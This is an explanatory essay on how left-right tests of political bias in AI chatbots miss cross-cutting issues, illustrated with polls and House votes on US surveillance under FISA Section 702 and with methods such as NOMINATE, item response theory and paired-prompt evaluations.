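# Cross-cutting issues that left-right tests of political bias in AI systems fail to capture

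## What a left-right test measures and which issues fall outside it

Researchers who test AI chatbots for political bias usually want to know whether a chatbot leans left or right. Suppose a chatbot sides with the security services whenever a user brings up surveillance, arguing that agents should be free to search Americans' messages without a warrant and playing down the risk of abuse. The chatbot plainly has a political lean, but it favours neither Democrats nor Republicans, because each party has large camps on both sides of the issue.

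Democrats and Republicans are each divided over whether the government sometimes has to sacrifice rights and freedoms to fight terrorism. In a March 2023 poll of 1,081 American adults, 55% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans thought it did, according to AP-NORC's *The public is divided on whether sacrificing some rights is needed* (2023). Some politicians also work across party lines on this issue. *Democrats and Republicans are skeptical of U.S. espionage, AP-NORC poll says* (Merchant and Fingerhut, 2023) reports that Pramila Jayapal, then chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Warren Davidson, of the conservative House Freedom Caucus, issued a joint statement against warrantless surveillance that year. Both wanted to reform Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. This law lets the US government carry out electronic surveillance of foreigners abroad without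 a warrant and compel American companies to help, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026). The agencies also collect Americans' messages in the process, and officers can search them.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next, based on patterns in an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions before releasing them to the public.

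Experiments have found that talking to a language model can shift a person's political attitudes, even when nobody set the model up to persuade. In July 2025, the White House began to require "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite both as background to the growing interest in what neutrality means for an AI system and how to measure it.

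### The left-right axis

A left-right axis is a single line on which people, parties or answers can be placed. The terms come from the French parliament after the Revolution of 1789, where radicals sat on the left and aristocrats on the right. In the United States today, left roughly means liberal and Democratic, and right means conservative and Republican. To place someone on the axis, a researcher decides in advance which answer to each question counts as left and which as right, then combines the answers into one score.

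There are good reasons to use a single left-right score. Opinions on different issues tend to go together. If someone wants stricter gun laws and legal abortion, one can make a decent guess at their view of taxes and a better one at their vote. A single score also makes it easy to compare dozens of models, or last year's version of a model with this year's. It fits the choice between two parties that American voters usually face. Much of the public complaint about chatbots is also partisan, and a left-right score directly addresses the suspicion that a chatbot favours the Democrats. Anyone who proposes a more complicated measure has to show that the simple one leaves out enough to justify the added complexity.

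A left-right test leaves out any disagreement that does not divide left from right. A researcher can record the surveillance chatbot's answers accurately and still be unable to place them on the left-right scale.

A score in the middle of the left-right line does not show that a model is neutral. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) points out that moderate opinions are political positions too. A model can also score in the middle by giving strongly left-wing answers to some questions and strongly right-wing answers to others, which cancel out.

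### Four kinds of issue

Whether an issue fits on the axis depends on the party gap and the split inside each party. The party gap is the difference in percentage points between the shares of the two parties that take a given side. The split is how many of a party's members disagree with the rest. A cross-cutting issue is one on which substantial parts of both main parties stand on each side. People easily confuse it with consensus issues, on which nearly everyone agrees, and with issues that divide the parties from each other or divide only one of them. The percentages below are invented, with nobody undecided.

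| Kind of issue | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 92% | 90% | 2 points |
| Party-line | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Splits one party | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Cross-cutting | 52% | 48% | 4 points |

The party gap alone cannot distinguish a consensus issue from a cross-cutting one, because it is tiny in both. But a chatbot that backs the consensus offends about a tenth of each party, while one that takes either side of the cross-cutting issue offends about half of each.

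The issue that splits one party is an in-between case, which a left-right test partly captures. If the parties are the same size, five out of six opponents in the invented example are Republicans, so opposition is a fair sign of a right-wing position. But a researcher who scores opposition as the right-wing answer will treat a chatbot that agrees with the other half of the Republicans as if it had sided with the Democrats.

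Real polls fit the table less neatly, mostly because many people are unsure, but one survey has items close to all four kinds. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) surveyed 1,003 adult citizens in June 2026. Some 82% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans wanted the government to be open about its use of AI in decisions, which is a consensus. Approval of President Trump's handling of surveillance followed party lines, at 4% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans. The question of whether the government may monitor the online activity of gun owners was cross-cutting, with a nearly even split among both Democrats (41% to 42%) and Republicans (45% to 43%).

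The collection of Americans' phone and internet data is the issue that comes closest to splitting one party. Democrats called it an unnecessary intrusion rather than a justified measure by 73% to 11%, while Republicans agreed by only 49% to 31%. The House of Representatives had divided similarly two months earlier, when Republicans disagreed over renewing Section 702 unchanged and all but four Democrats opposed doing so, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026).

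Sampling error could explain the party gap on gun owners, but not the party-line result. The margin of error is 4 points for the whole sample. A rough calculation puts it at about 7 points each for the roughly 350 Democrats and 284 Republicans, and at about 10 for the gap between them. The true gap on gun owners could therefore be zero, or twice the 4 points in the survey.

"Substantial" has no exact threshold either. In the same survey, 48% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats were willing to give up more privacy for less crime and terrorism, while 29% and 40% were not. Both parties have a sizeable group on each side, so the issue is cross-cutting by the definition above. But the parties also differ by 18 points in their willingness to give up privacy, so a left-right test would capture some of the disagreement. Many real issues probably resemble this one more than the neat example in the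 last row of the table.

How much Republicans and Democrats disagree about surveillance depends on who is being monitored, so it would be a mistake to call surveillance as a whole a cross-cutting issue. When YouGov asked about monitoring people with mental illness instead of gun owners, 64% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats found it acceptable, a gap of 37 points. A year earlier, YouGov (2025) found that 78% of Republicans, but fewer than half of Democrats, accepted the monitoring of international students. For suspected terrorists, the shares were close to a consensus, at 92% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats.

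This also casts some doubt on the gun-owner result. Republicans may be more willing than Democrats to accept monitoring in general but more protective of gun owners. If so, these two partisan attitudes cancelled out, and the even split is weak evidence for a separate dimension of politics, meaning a disagreement about liberty and security that would explain people's views on many issues.

Immigration also divides people differently depending on the question. *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026) sorted 10,357 American adults into nine groups by their values instead of their party, so some groups contain a fair number of people from the other side. Support for a national effort to deport undocumented immigrants ranges from 27% to 81% across the four right-leaning groups and never passes 15% in any left-leaning group. The share that calls secure borders extremely or very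 important ranges from 20% to 74% across the left-leaning groups and is at least 83% in every right-leaning group. One immigration question therefore splits mainly the right, while another splits mainly the left. For test design, the unit that matters is the item, meaning a single question or statement, because a heading such as "immigration" or "surveillance" is too broad to classify.

The partisan lean of an item can also change over time. Merchant and Fingerhut report that in 2011, 69% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats thought it was sometimes necessary to sacrifice freedoms in response to threats. By 2023, the Republican figure had dropped to 44%, while the Democratic figure had barely changed, at 55%. Both parties were substantially divided in both years, so the item was cross-cutting throughout, but "yes" had changed from the more Republican answer to the more Democratic one. A test-writer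 who marked "yes" as right-wing in 2011 would have had the scoring backwards by 2023. Answers to a 2026 YouGov question about giving up privacy suggest that the lean may have reversed again, though the question was worded differently.

Both parties can split about evenly in a survey without having real camps inside them, because some respondents have never given the matter much thought and may pick an answer more or less at random. AP-NORC found no partisan difference over Edward Snowden's leak of intelligence secrets, for instance, but nearly half of the public had no opinion about it. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency who wants Section 702 extended, told Merchant and Fingerhut that some of the subject "gets pretty technical". That is a convenient argument for a supporter of the law to make when the public is sceptical, but it is a fair warning about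 polls. This problem applies much less to members of Congress, who have to take a position in public.

### Position tests and treatment tests

A position test measures which side a model takes. An example question is "Should the FBI need a warrant before it searches Americans' messages in an intelligence database? Answer yes or no." Many position tests are political quizzes originally written for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes these quizzes as an imperfect proxy for a chatbot's leanings and the tool outside evaluators use most often.

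A treatment test measures whether a model serves people on opposing sides equally well. The researcher sends paired prompts, which are two requests on one topic from opposing positions, and compares the answers. One request might be "Write a short speech in favour of a warrant requirement for these searches", and the other might be for a speech against it. The model has been even-handed on this pair if it is equally willing to write both speeches and writes them equally well, however it answers the yes-or-no question.

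The surveillance chatbot could go undetected by either test, though for different reasons. If a position test asks about surveillance, the chatbot answers "no warrant" every time, but its score doesn't show this lean because the answer is neither left nor right. The test may also have no question about surveillance.

On a treatment test, the same chatbot might write both speeches well and show its preference only when a user asks for a recommendation. A researcher could then compare a thousand pairs of speeches without finding that preference. If the chatbot did write a weak speech for the warrant requirement, the test would detect it, provided that the researcher had included that pair. But a researcher who creates pairs by imagining what a liberal and a conservative would each request may not think of it, since many liberals and many conservatives would request the same speech. This is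 a risk in practice. Stray and colleagues write that AI companies' neutrality evaluations consider only liberal or conservative slant, whereas their own study sorts people by their position on each issue.

If a chatbot with a very large number of users always backed the agencies, it would be helping one side of a real dispute over what the state may do, and people in both parties would have reason to object. A left-right test would miss this lean. One could argue that this matters little, because a lean that pleases half of each party gives neither party an advantage at an election.

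How much a left-right test misses depends partly on how many of a person's views follow from their place on the left-right axis. The nine groups that Kiley and colleagues describe give mixed evidence on this. About 38% of the public belongs to four groups that each have strongly ideological views and firm loyalty to one party. The rest have more mixed values, although many of them also clearly prefer one party.

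A model's left-right score also depends on how the test is built. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that language models gave left-leaning answers to a Swiss policy questionnaire but voted closer to the centre on real Swiss referenda.

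## How a model can lean and still score as balanced

Political scientists often describe political positions as points in a space, and this spatial model shows how a lean can disappear from a left-right score. *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition* (Hindmoor) traces the idea to 1929, when the economist Harold Hotelling imagined two shops choosing where to open on a main street and suggested that rival parties choose their policies in much the same way. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, replaced the street with a scale from 0 on the left to 100 on the right. Each voter has a favourite point on the scale and likes a position less the further it lies from that point.

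Downs also explained why voters would use a single scale. Comparing all the policies of two parties takes far too long, so voters compare the parties' ideologies instead and treat these as "samples of all the differentiating stands". An issue on which the parties do not differ doesn't help a voter choose between them. A left-right axis is therefore a sensible shortcut for picking a party, but a poor guide to disputes that divide both parties internally.

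Critics soon challenged this theory's assumption that politics is one-dimensional. Stokes (1963), in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, argued that the space in which American parties compete is "very unlike a single ideological dimension". He also pointed to Norway, where the farmers' party called itself the Center party. By using a name that was neutral on the main axis of Norwegian politics, the party invited people to ignore that axis and rally to its own cause. A party like this could be placed at 50 on Downs's scale and still have strong views about farming.

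### Positions as points and issues as directions

A second line, at right angles to the first, turns the scale into a map. The first coordinate runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and the second from −1 (always sides with civil liberties) to +1 (always sides with the security services). Every voter, politician or chatbot has a point on the map. Researchers call it an ideal point when they estimate it from votes or answers.

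Each issue is a direction on this map. A question about taxes might point along the left-right axis, so that a person's likely answer depends on how far left or right they are, not on how far up or down. A question about warrants might point straight up, and many issues run diagonally.

Enelow and Hinich (1982), in *Ideology, Issues, and the Spatial Theory of Elections*, studied how voters connect ideology with issues. In their approach, voters use a candidate's place on an ideological axis to predict the candidate's stand on each issue. With one axis, the prediction has a simple form:

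predicted stand = b + v × position on the axis

Here b is the stand voters expect from a candidate at the zero point of the axis, and v is the difference in policy they expect from a given difference in ideology. On taxes, v is large. If v is zero, voters predict the same stand for every candidate, whatever the candidate's ideology. This happens on both consensus issues and perfectly cross-cutting ones. Enelow and Hinich (1994), in *A Test of the Predictive Dimensions Model in Spatial Voting Theory*, checked a consequence of their model against a survey from the 1980 American election and found strong support for it.

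A left-right score is a projection. To find it, drop a perpendicular line from a model's point to the left-right axis and read off where it lands. In arithmetic, multiply each coordinate of the point by the matching coordinate of the axis, which is (1, 0), and add the results. For a surveillance-friendly chatbot at (0, 0.8), this gives:

0 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0

The chatbot gets the same score as one at (0, 0), which has no lean, and one at (0, −0.8), which nearly always takes the civil-liberties side. A thousand more tax questions would measure the first coordinate very precisely but leave the second unknown.

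Real issues are rarely at an exact right angle to the left-right axis. If an issue is at an angle θ to the axis, a lean of 0.8 on that issue produces a left-right score of 0.8 × cos θ. At 60 degrees the score is 0.4, and at 80 degrees it is about 0.14. A researcher who saw 0.14 would probably report a nearly neutral model with a faint partisan tilt, and would be wrong about both the size of the lean and its subject.

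Adding a second axis helps, but only with disagreements that line up with that axis. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) places models and real parties on a map with an economic left-right axis and a cultural axis, which runs from green and libertarian to traditional and authoritarian. The cultural axis covers civil liberties, immigration and cultural values, so a model that supported surveillance but was relaxed about immigration could still land in the middle.

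### Two wings in each party

An example without geometry shows the same effect. Suppose an electorate has two parties of equal size, each split evenly into a wing that supports surveillance and a wing that opposes it. The table shows how often three imaginary models agree with each group on surveillance questions.

| Group | Model that always backs surveillance | Model that always opposes it | Model that answers at random |
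|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-surveillance Democrats | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Anti-surveillance Democrats | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Pro-surveillance Republicans | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Anti-surveillance Republicans | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All Democrats | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All Republicans | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All three models have identical scores in the last two rows, perfectly balanced between the parties, even though the first model never agrees with half of the electorate and the second never agrees with the other half.

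The 2026 YouGov question about monitoring gun owners comes very close to this. Whichever answer a model gave, between 49% and 51% of the people in each party who had an opinion would agree with it.

When support for a policy differs more between left and right, a left-right test detects part of a model's lean but misclassifies it as partisan. If 30% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support surveillance, a model that always backs it agrees with Republicans twice as often as with Democrats, so it looks right-wing.

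### How these issues drop out of a test

A cross-cutting issue can disappear when a researcher chooses the topics, labels the answers or averages the results.

The most obvious way for a test to miss a model's lean on a cross-cutting issue is to choose topics on which the parties disagree. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compared the language of AI models with that of members of Congress. For each party, he picked 1,000 two-word terms that its members used often and the other party's members used much less. The Democratic terms included "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and the Republican terms included "southern border". This selection excludes any phrase that both parties use equally often, however sharply its users disagree about the subject.

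The method works well for its purpose. When Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets, the results correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' political bias. But those ratings also use a left-right scale, so this check could not have revealed a missing dimension.

In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) criticise tests that rely on a single axis and include less partisan topics in their own. They calculated a partisan score from questions on the presidential election, immigration, abortion and which party handles various issues better. For foreign policy, discrimination, climate change, misinformation and the country's most important problem, they instead measured things such as how much concern a model expressed or how accurate it was. These measures are a useful addition, but they show how a model engages with those topics, not which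 camp it favours.

Statistics can do the same filtering automatically. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, trained copies of two language models to be liberal or conservative, and kept the originals for comparison. They then collected answers to 105 statements and used item response theory, a method for working out how much each question reveals about the person or model answering it. In its basic form, the chance of a given answer depends on this product:

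α × (θ − β)

θ is the model's position on the left-right axis, β is the position at which the answer becomes more likely than not, and α is the item's weight. If liberal and conservative models answer an item alike, its weight comes out close to zero. The product is then close to zero for every model, and the item has almost no effect on the score.

An accurate test of left and right should filter out statements that don't separate the two, just as a spelling test should drop words that good and bad spellers get wrong equally often. The result becomes misleading when people read it as a measure of political bias in general. Here the filter had little to remove, because none of the 105 statements is about government surveillance or drugs. The closest is probably a proposal to stop state and local governments from publishing the names and addresses of gun owners.

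Other issues are included in the test, but the answers are hard to label. Rozado had a language model classify policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. None of these labels clearly fits a recommendation to allow warrantless searches. Calling it centrist would make a firm position look moderate, while calling it left or right would record a partisan lean that isn't there. Theory does not settle the question either. Stokes describes Downs's scale as one of more or less government intervention, which would make a large surveillance programme left-wing, and many security hawks would object to that. A researcher could also exclude such answers to avoid mislabelling them, but the test would then miss the lean they show.

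Forcing every statement to be labeled left or right can produce odd results even on familiar subjects. Wachter and colleagues list the statements they recoded as left-leaning, and the rest count as right-leaning. Agreeing that freedom of religion is a pillar of a just society therefore counts as right-wing, although most liberals would agree too, and agreeing that migrants should be grateful for being allowed to stay counts as left-wing. Their weighting can reduce the effect of these labels on the score because, unlike a plain average, it gives little weight to items that do not separate liberal from conservative models.

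Averaging creates another problem, because opposite leans cancel out. An appendix to the same paper quotes a standard definition of libertarians as conservative on economic questions and liberal on social ones. Someone who scores +0.8 on economic questions and −0.8 on social ones averages zero, as does a person with no strong views. Rozado's final ranking also averages four measures into one number, and one of them comes from quizzes that originally had separate economic and social scales.

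Some models do lean left on some topics and right on others. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) examined reward models, which are programs that rate a language model's answers during training. These reward models rated right-leaning statements higher on taxes and left-leaning ones higher on climate, energy and labour unions. The opposite leans only partly cancelled out, since nearly all of the reward models still leaned left overall. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research that found the same kind of topic-by-topic variation, but describes the overall left-wing lean as well established.

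Forced labels and averaging can also together hide a model's view of surveillance. A test's author might label support for monitoring gun owners as left-wing (−1) and support for monitoring foreign students as right-wing (+1). A chatbot that accepts both kinds of monitoring would then score zero, and so would one that rejects both. Separate scores for each topic would expose a model that is right-wing on taxes and left-wing on climate, but they would not help here, because both items are about surveillance. The researcher would have to publish the answers item by item.

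### Why paired prompts need no axis

Treatment tests avoid most of these problems. Anthropic tests its model Claude with paired prompts and checks whether the two answers are similar in depth and engagement. Its *Election safeguards update* gives an example of a failure, in which a model defends one position at length and offers a single sentence for the other.

A grader can notice that without knowing which position is left-wing, so the two sides could be called A and B. A pair of speeches for and against a warrant requirement is as easy to grade as a pair on healthcare, and nobody has to decide whether warrants are a Democratic or a Republican cause. Failures also don't cancel out. If a model writes a poor speech for A in one pair and for B in the next, both pairs count against it.

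The grader still has to use judgement. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes two AI graders that seemed to weigh the criteria differently, with Claude putting more emphasis on whether the two answers were comparable in substance and presentation. A grader that favoured surveillance might also rate the arguments for it as more convincing, but this would be a bias in the grading rather than a limit of the method.

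The list of topics mainly determines what a treatment test can miss. Even if the list includes surveillance, one bad pair in a thousand would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points. But developers do not have to choose topics based on what the parties fight over. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes starting from a set of prompts meant to represent what users bring up.

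How the prompts describe the two sides also matters. Anthropic illustrates its method with a pair of prompts on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies, which works because the parties have different policies. The same wording would distort a pair about surveillance. If one prompt came from "a Democrat who wants warrants" and the other from "a Republican who does not", a difference between the answers could be due to the party or to the position. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need four prompts, one for each bloc in the table above. Leaving out the parties is simpler, and it is enough if the question is only whether the model treats both positions equally well.

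### Issues with three camps

A pair of prompts covers two sides, but some disputes have more. On Section 702, one camp might want to renew the law unchanged, another to renew it with a warrant requirement, and a third to let it expire. A pair for and against renewal has no clear place for the second camp, and a pair for and against warrants has no clear place for the third. A model could pass the test by writing excellent speeches for unchanged renewal and for expiry, yet argue poorly for the positions in between.

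The researcher can compare every camp with every other. Three camps make three pairs and four camps make six, which is manageable for a few topics but tedious for hundreds.

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a standard that works for any number of camps. He would survey people in each camp and ask whether an answer fairly includes their view. The best answer is the one with the highest approval in its least satisfied camp. Suppose one answer about Section 702 is approved by 80%, 75% and 20% of people in the three camps, and another by 60% in each. A test that compares only the first two camps favours the first answer. Stray's rule favours the second, because its lowest approval is 60% instead of 20%.

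This approach takes its sides from the issue rather than the parties, so it avoids the four-bloc problem. But someone has to decide which camps count. If a tiny group rejects every answer that mentions its opponents, giving it equal standing would lower the approval that all sides can share.

### Whether anything important lies off the axis

The examples so far show what could happen, but a defender of left-right tests can accept them and reply that the blind spot matters only if real people and models differ in ways the axis does not capture. If everyone's view of surveillance followed from their place on the left-right axis, all the points on the map would lie along one line. The score would then lose no information, and the model at (0, 0.8) would exist only in theory.

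One part of the reply could be right without the other. *An analysis of voter predictive dimensions* (1997) finds that voters mostly use one economic and one social axis, which suggests that people disagree in more than one dimension. Chatbots could still all hold about the same position on the social axis, and measuring it would then be useless for ranking them. The position itself would still matter, because if every popular chatbot sided with the security services, users could not escape the lean by switching to another one.

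The study of parliamentary votes does not settle this. The models it examined cluster tightly on the two-axis map but could still differ in ways the map leaves out. The study also found that parties' votes alone could recover 81% to 97% of the variation in their positions on the two axes. Voting therefore strongly reflects those positions, but defending left-right tests requires evidence of the reverse, that a position on the axis predicts votes, and predicts votes on surveillance about as well as votes on taxes.

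## What votes in Congress show about surveillance and the left-right axis

Congress is a good test of how well the left-right axis predicts votes, because its members have to vote on both taxes and surveillance. Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, analysed almost every recorded vote, or roll call, from 1789 to 1985. Their method, NOMINATE, is still widely used. Lewis, Poole and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime NOMINATE Ideology and Related Data*, publish NOMINATE scores on the Voteview website and update them as members vote.

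### How NOMINATE turns votes into positions

NOMINATE gives every legislator an ideal point and every roll call two points, one for the outcome if the motion passes and one for the outcome if it fails. Legislators tend to vote for the outcome closer to them. A cutting line runs halfway between the two outcomes, and the method predicts that legislators on one side will vote yes and those on the other side no. With a single dimension, the cutting line is a point on the axis.

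Legislators sometimes vote for the more distant outcome, perhaps because of local interests or a deal with colleagues. NOMINATE therefore predicts a probability instead of a certain vote. It first calculates how much an outcome appeals to a legislator:

appeal = β × exp(−d² / 8)

Here d is the distance between the legislator and the outcome, and β is the weight of position relative to everything else that influences a vote. The chance of a yes vote is then:

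exp(appeal of yes) / [exp(appeal of yes) + exp(appeal of no)]

Suppose β is 10, and a legislator is 0.2 from the yes outcome and 1 from the no outcome. The appeal is about 9.95 for yes and 8.82 for no, which gives a 75% chance of a yes vote. A legislator on the cutting line has a 50% chance of voting yes.

None of these points is known in advance, so a computer searches for the positions that make the legislators' actual votes most probable. For the two-dimensional version, Poole and Rosenthal estimated about 304,000 numbers from 10.4 million individual votes.

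The calculation uses only how each member voted, not the member's party or the subject of the vote. Two members who often vote together end up close together, even if they have different reasons. Researchers call the main dimension left-right because of where familiar politicians and bills fall on it.

### How many votes one dimension explains

Poole and Rosenthal found that one dimension correctly classifies about 80% of individual votes, and that a second adds about 3 percentage points. A third improved the results for the Senate by only 1 point and required estimating more than 77,000 extra numbers. Voteview reports that two dimensions correctly classify 88% of 15.7 million votes in a later calculation that places both chambers on one map.

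These percentages need a baseline, because many roll calls are lopsided and guessing the winning side predicts most votes correctly. Voteview's two-dimensional map makes 64% fewer errors than that guess. Since the map is right 88% of the time, this implies that the guess is right about two-thirds of the time. The map's improvement over the guess is large, and it is the best evidence in this section for the left-right axis, because the main dimension accounts for most of it.

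The second dimension has covered different disputes at different times. In the 1840s it separated northerners from southerners within both the Democratic and Whig parties, and from the 1870s to the 1930s it separated eastern from western Republicans. After the Second World War it mostly captured the split between northern and southern Democrats over civil rights. The Senate's vote on the Civil Rights Act of 1964 divided almost entirely along the second dimension, while votes on the minimum wage and most other economic questions followed the first. In recent Congresses, a single liberal-conservative score alone has accounted for most votes.

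The left-right axis predicts votes poorly only when an issue divides members of Congress in a different direction from most other issues. A split within both parties isn't enough to show that this has happened. Many of the most important post-war votes, including the 1978 vote on the Panama Canal treaty, divided both parties. But the cutting lines of most votes, which separate likely supporters from likely opponents, ran roughly parallel, so a single dimension still predicted those votes fairly well.

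### Surveillance votes since 2013

The House of Representatives has voted on proposals to restrict surveillance programmes and on proposals to renew them. These votes have to be compared separately, because a member can want both to keep a programme and to limit it.

In July 2013, a month after Edward Snowden's leak, Justin Amash, a Republican from Michigan, proposed an amendment to defund the National Security Agency's mass collection of Americans' phone records. The House rejected it by 217 to 205, and TheBlaze's *House rejects amendment to defund NSA program* (2013) gives the party split. In April 2024, the House voted on an amendment requiring the government to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages in the material collected under Section 702. The amendment failed on a tie of 212 to 212, according to Roll Call's *House approves surveillance authority reauthorization bill*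 (2024).

The House renewed Section 702 on 12 April 2024 by 273 to 147. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of April 12, 2024* (2024) gives the party split. On 29 April 2026 the House backed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191, with 42 Democrats for and 22 Republicans against, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026). On 11 June it rejected a short extension by 198 to 218, with seven Democrats for and 19 Republicans against, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

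The table's last column shows how many votes one would predict correctly by assuming that every member votes with their party's majority. The full party splits for 2026 are calculated from the totals, assuming that every member was a Democrat or a Republican.

| Vote | President | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour | Party gap | Votes predicted by party alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrictions** | | | | | |
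| Defund phone-record collection, July 2013 | Obama | 41% (94 of 228) | 57% (111 of 194) | 16 points | 58% |
| Require a warrant, April 2024 | Biden | 60% (128 of 214) | 40% (84 of 210) | 20 points | 60% |
| **Renewals of Section 702** | | | | | |
| April 2024 | Biden | 59% (126 of 214) | 71% (147 of 206) | 12 points | 65% |
| 29 April 2026 | Trump | 90% (193 of 215) | 20% (42 of 211) | 70 points | 85% |
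| 11 June 2026 | Trump | 91% (191 of 210) | 3% (7 of 206) | 88 points | 94% |

The proposed restrictions on bulk phone records in 2013 and on searches of messages in 2024 both cut across party lines. At least 40% of each party took each side, and a member's party predicted their vote only slightly better than chance. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support the 2013 restriction, while Republicans were more likely to support the 2024 one. This is not a clean reversal, because the two proposals covered different kinds of surveillance.

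The 2024 renewal was also cross-cutting, dividing both parties. Most members of each party voted yes, so using party to predict votes was no more accurate than guessing yes for everyone. Two years later, the issue had become largely partisan, and party alone predicted 85% of the votes on one renewal and 94% on another.

A test question asking whether Congress should renew Section 702 would have been nearly useless for separating left from right in April 2024 but excellent by June 2026, when "yes" was the Republican answer.

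### Why the parties moved apart

One explanation is that members trust the security services more when their own party holds the White House. This fits the renewals well, since Democrats were more willing than Republicans to renew the law under Joe Biden and far less willing under Donald Trump. Republicans controlled the House both times, so a change in control cannot explain the difference.

The idea that lawmakers' votes on surveillance depend on whether their party holds the White House does not fit the 2013 vote on the Amash amendment. Barack Obama opposed the amendment, yet most Democrats voted for it and most Republicans voted against it. Mother Jones' *Amash Amendment to Defund NSA Phone Program Fails in House* (2013) notes that the leaders of both parties, including John Boehner and Nancy Pelosi, sided with Obama. Perhaps even more Democrats would have supported the amendment under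 a Republican president, in which case control of the White House still affected the vote, but less than other factors did.

By 2024, Republicans also had a new reason to distrust the agencies. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) describes a coalition of liberal Democrats concerned about privacy and Republicans still suspicious because of the investigation into links between Russia and Trump's 2016 campaign. That suspicion could explain why Republicans were more in favor of requiring a warrant than Democrats were in 2024. It cannot explain why about 90% of Republicans voted for renewal in 2026, unless having Trump in office mattered more to most of them.

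Another explanation for the 2026 votes is Democratic opposition to Bill Pulte, a housing official and Trump loyalist whom the president chose as acting director of national intelligence. Democratic leaders refused to negotiate over surveillance unless Trump reversed the choice. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and normally a strong supporter of Section 702, called the law in Pulte's hands "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old", according to Roll Call.

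The dispute over Pulte came too late to explain most of the change. The party gap had already risen from 12 to 70 points by 29 April, when Himes was among the 42 Democrats who voted for renewal. Two weeks earlier, all but four Democrats had opposed an unchanged 18-month extension. That vote is weaker evidence of their views than a vote on the bill itself would be, because the House Republican Cloakroom's *Vote Series III* (2026) lists it as a vote on the rules for debating the bill, and members usually follow their party on procedure.

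Democrats may also have disliked the contents of the April bill. Republican holdouts had obtained an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, according to the Washington Examiner's *42 House Democrats bail Johnson out on three-year extension* (2026). The bill also had no warrant requirement, so a Democrat could have objected to that, the ban, the president or all three.

A better test of the Pulte explanation compares two short extensions. On 30 April the House passed a stopgap until 12 June by 261 to 111, according to Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 515* (2026). About 215 Republicans had voted the previous day, so at least 40 or so Democrats must have supported the stopgap. On 11 June, only seven Democrats supported another short extension without changes. Both bills needed a two-thirds majority. The main change in the six weeks between the votes was the choice of Pulte,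 which probably explains most of the lost Democratic votes.

The two explanations seem to apply to different stages. Trump's presidency is the most likely reason for the large gap in April, although five votes over 13 years are too few to rule out others. The dispute over Pulte then turned most of the Democrats who were still willing to renew the law against doing so.

Republican opposition barely changed in the meantime. Twenty Republicans voted against the 18-month extension in mid-April, 22 against the three-year renewal and 19 against the extension in June. After the June vote, Thomas Massie of Kentucky said that Congress would have to include a warrant requirement if it wanted Republicans to pass the bill (DeCamp, 2026, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*). In 2024, 128 Republicans had supported the same demand.

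### Where the law stands

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the agencies are still collecting messages under it. A special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and its March 2026 approval is still in force despite the lapse. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the Brennan Center's calculation that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. In November, the attorney general and the heads of the CIA and of national intelligence asked Congress to restore the law.

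Supporters of the law want to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets, but as of 18 November it was unclear whether they would succeed. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, yet Himes wants to act before the new majority takes over because "it's going to be a very different 702" if Congress renews it next year, Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*.

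Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator on the other side, opposes renewal without major reforms. Sledge (2026) writes in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support for the law collapsed over Pulte, but not permanently. The Democratic camps of 2024 still exist, although the near-unanimous vote in June hid them. The gap between the parties could shrink again as quickly as it grew.

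### When both extremes vote together

NOMINATE and similar methods are known to have trouble with votes that unite the far left and the far right. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) gives an example from early 2019, when Republicans and some left-wing Democrats in the House voted for opposite reasons against a bill to avoid a government shutdown. The Republicans objected that it did not fund a border wall, and the Democrats objected that it did too little to cut funding for border detention.

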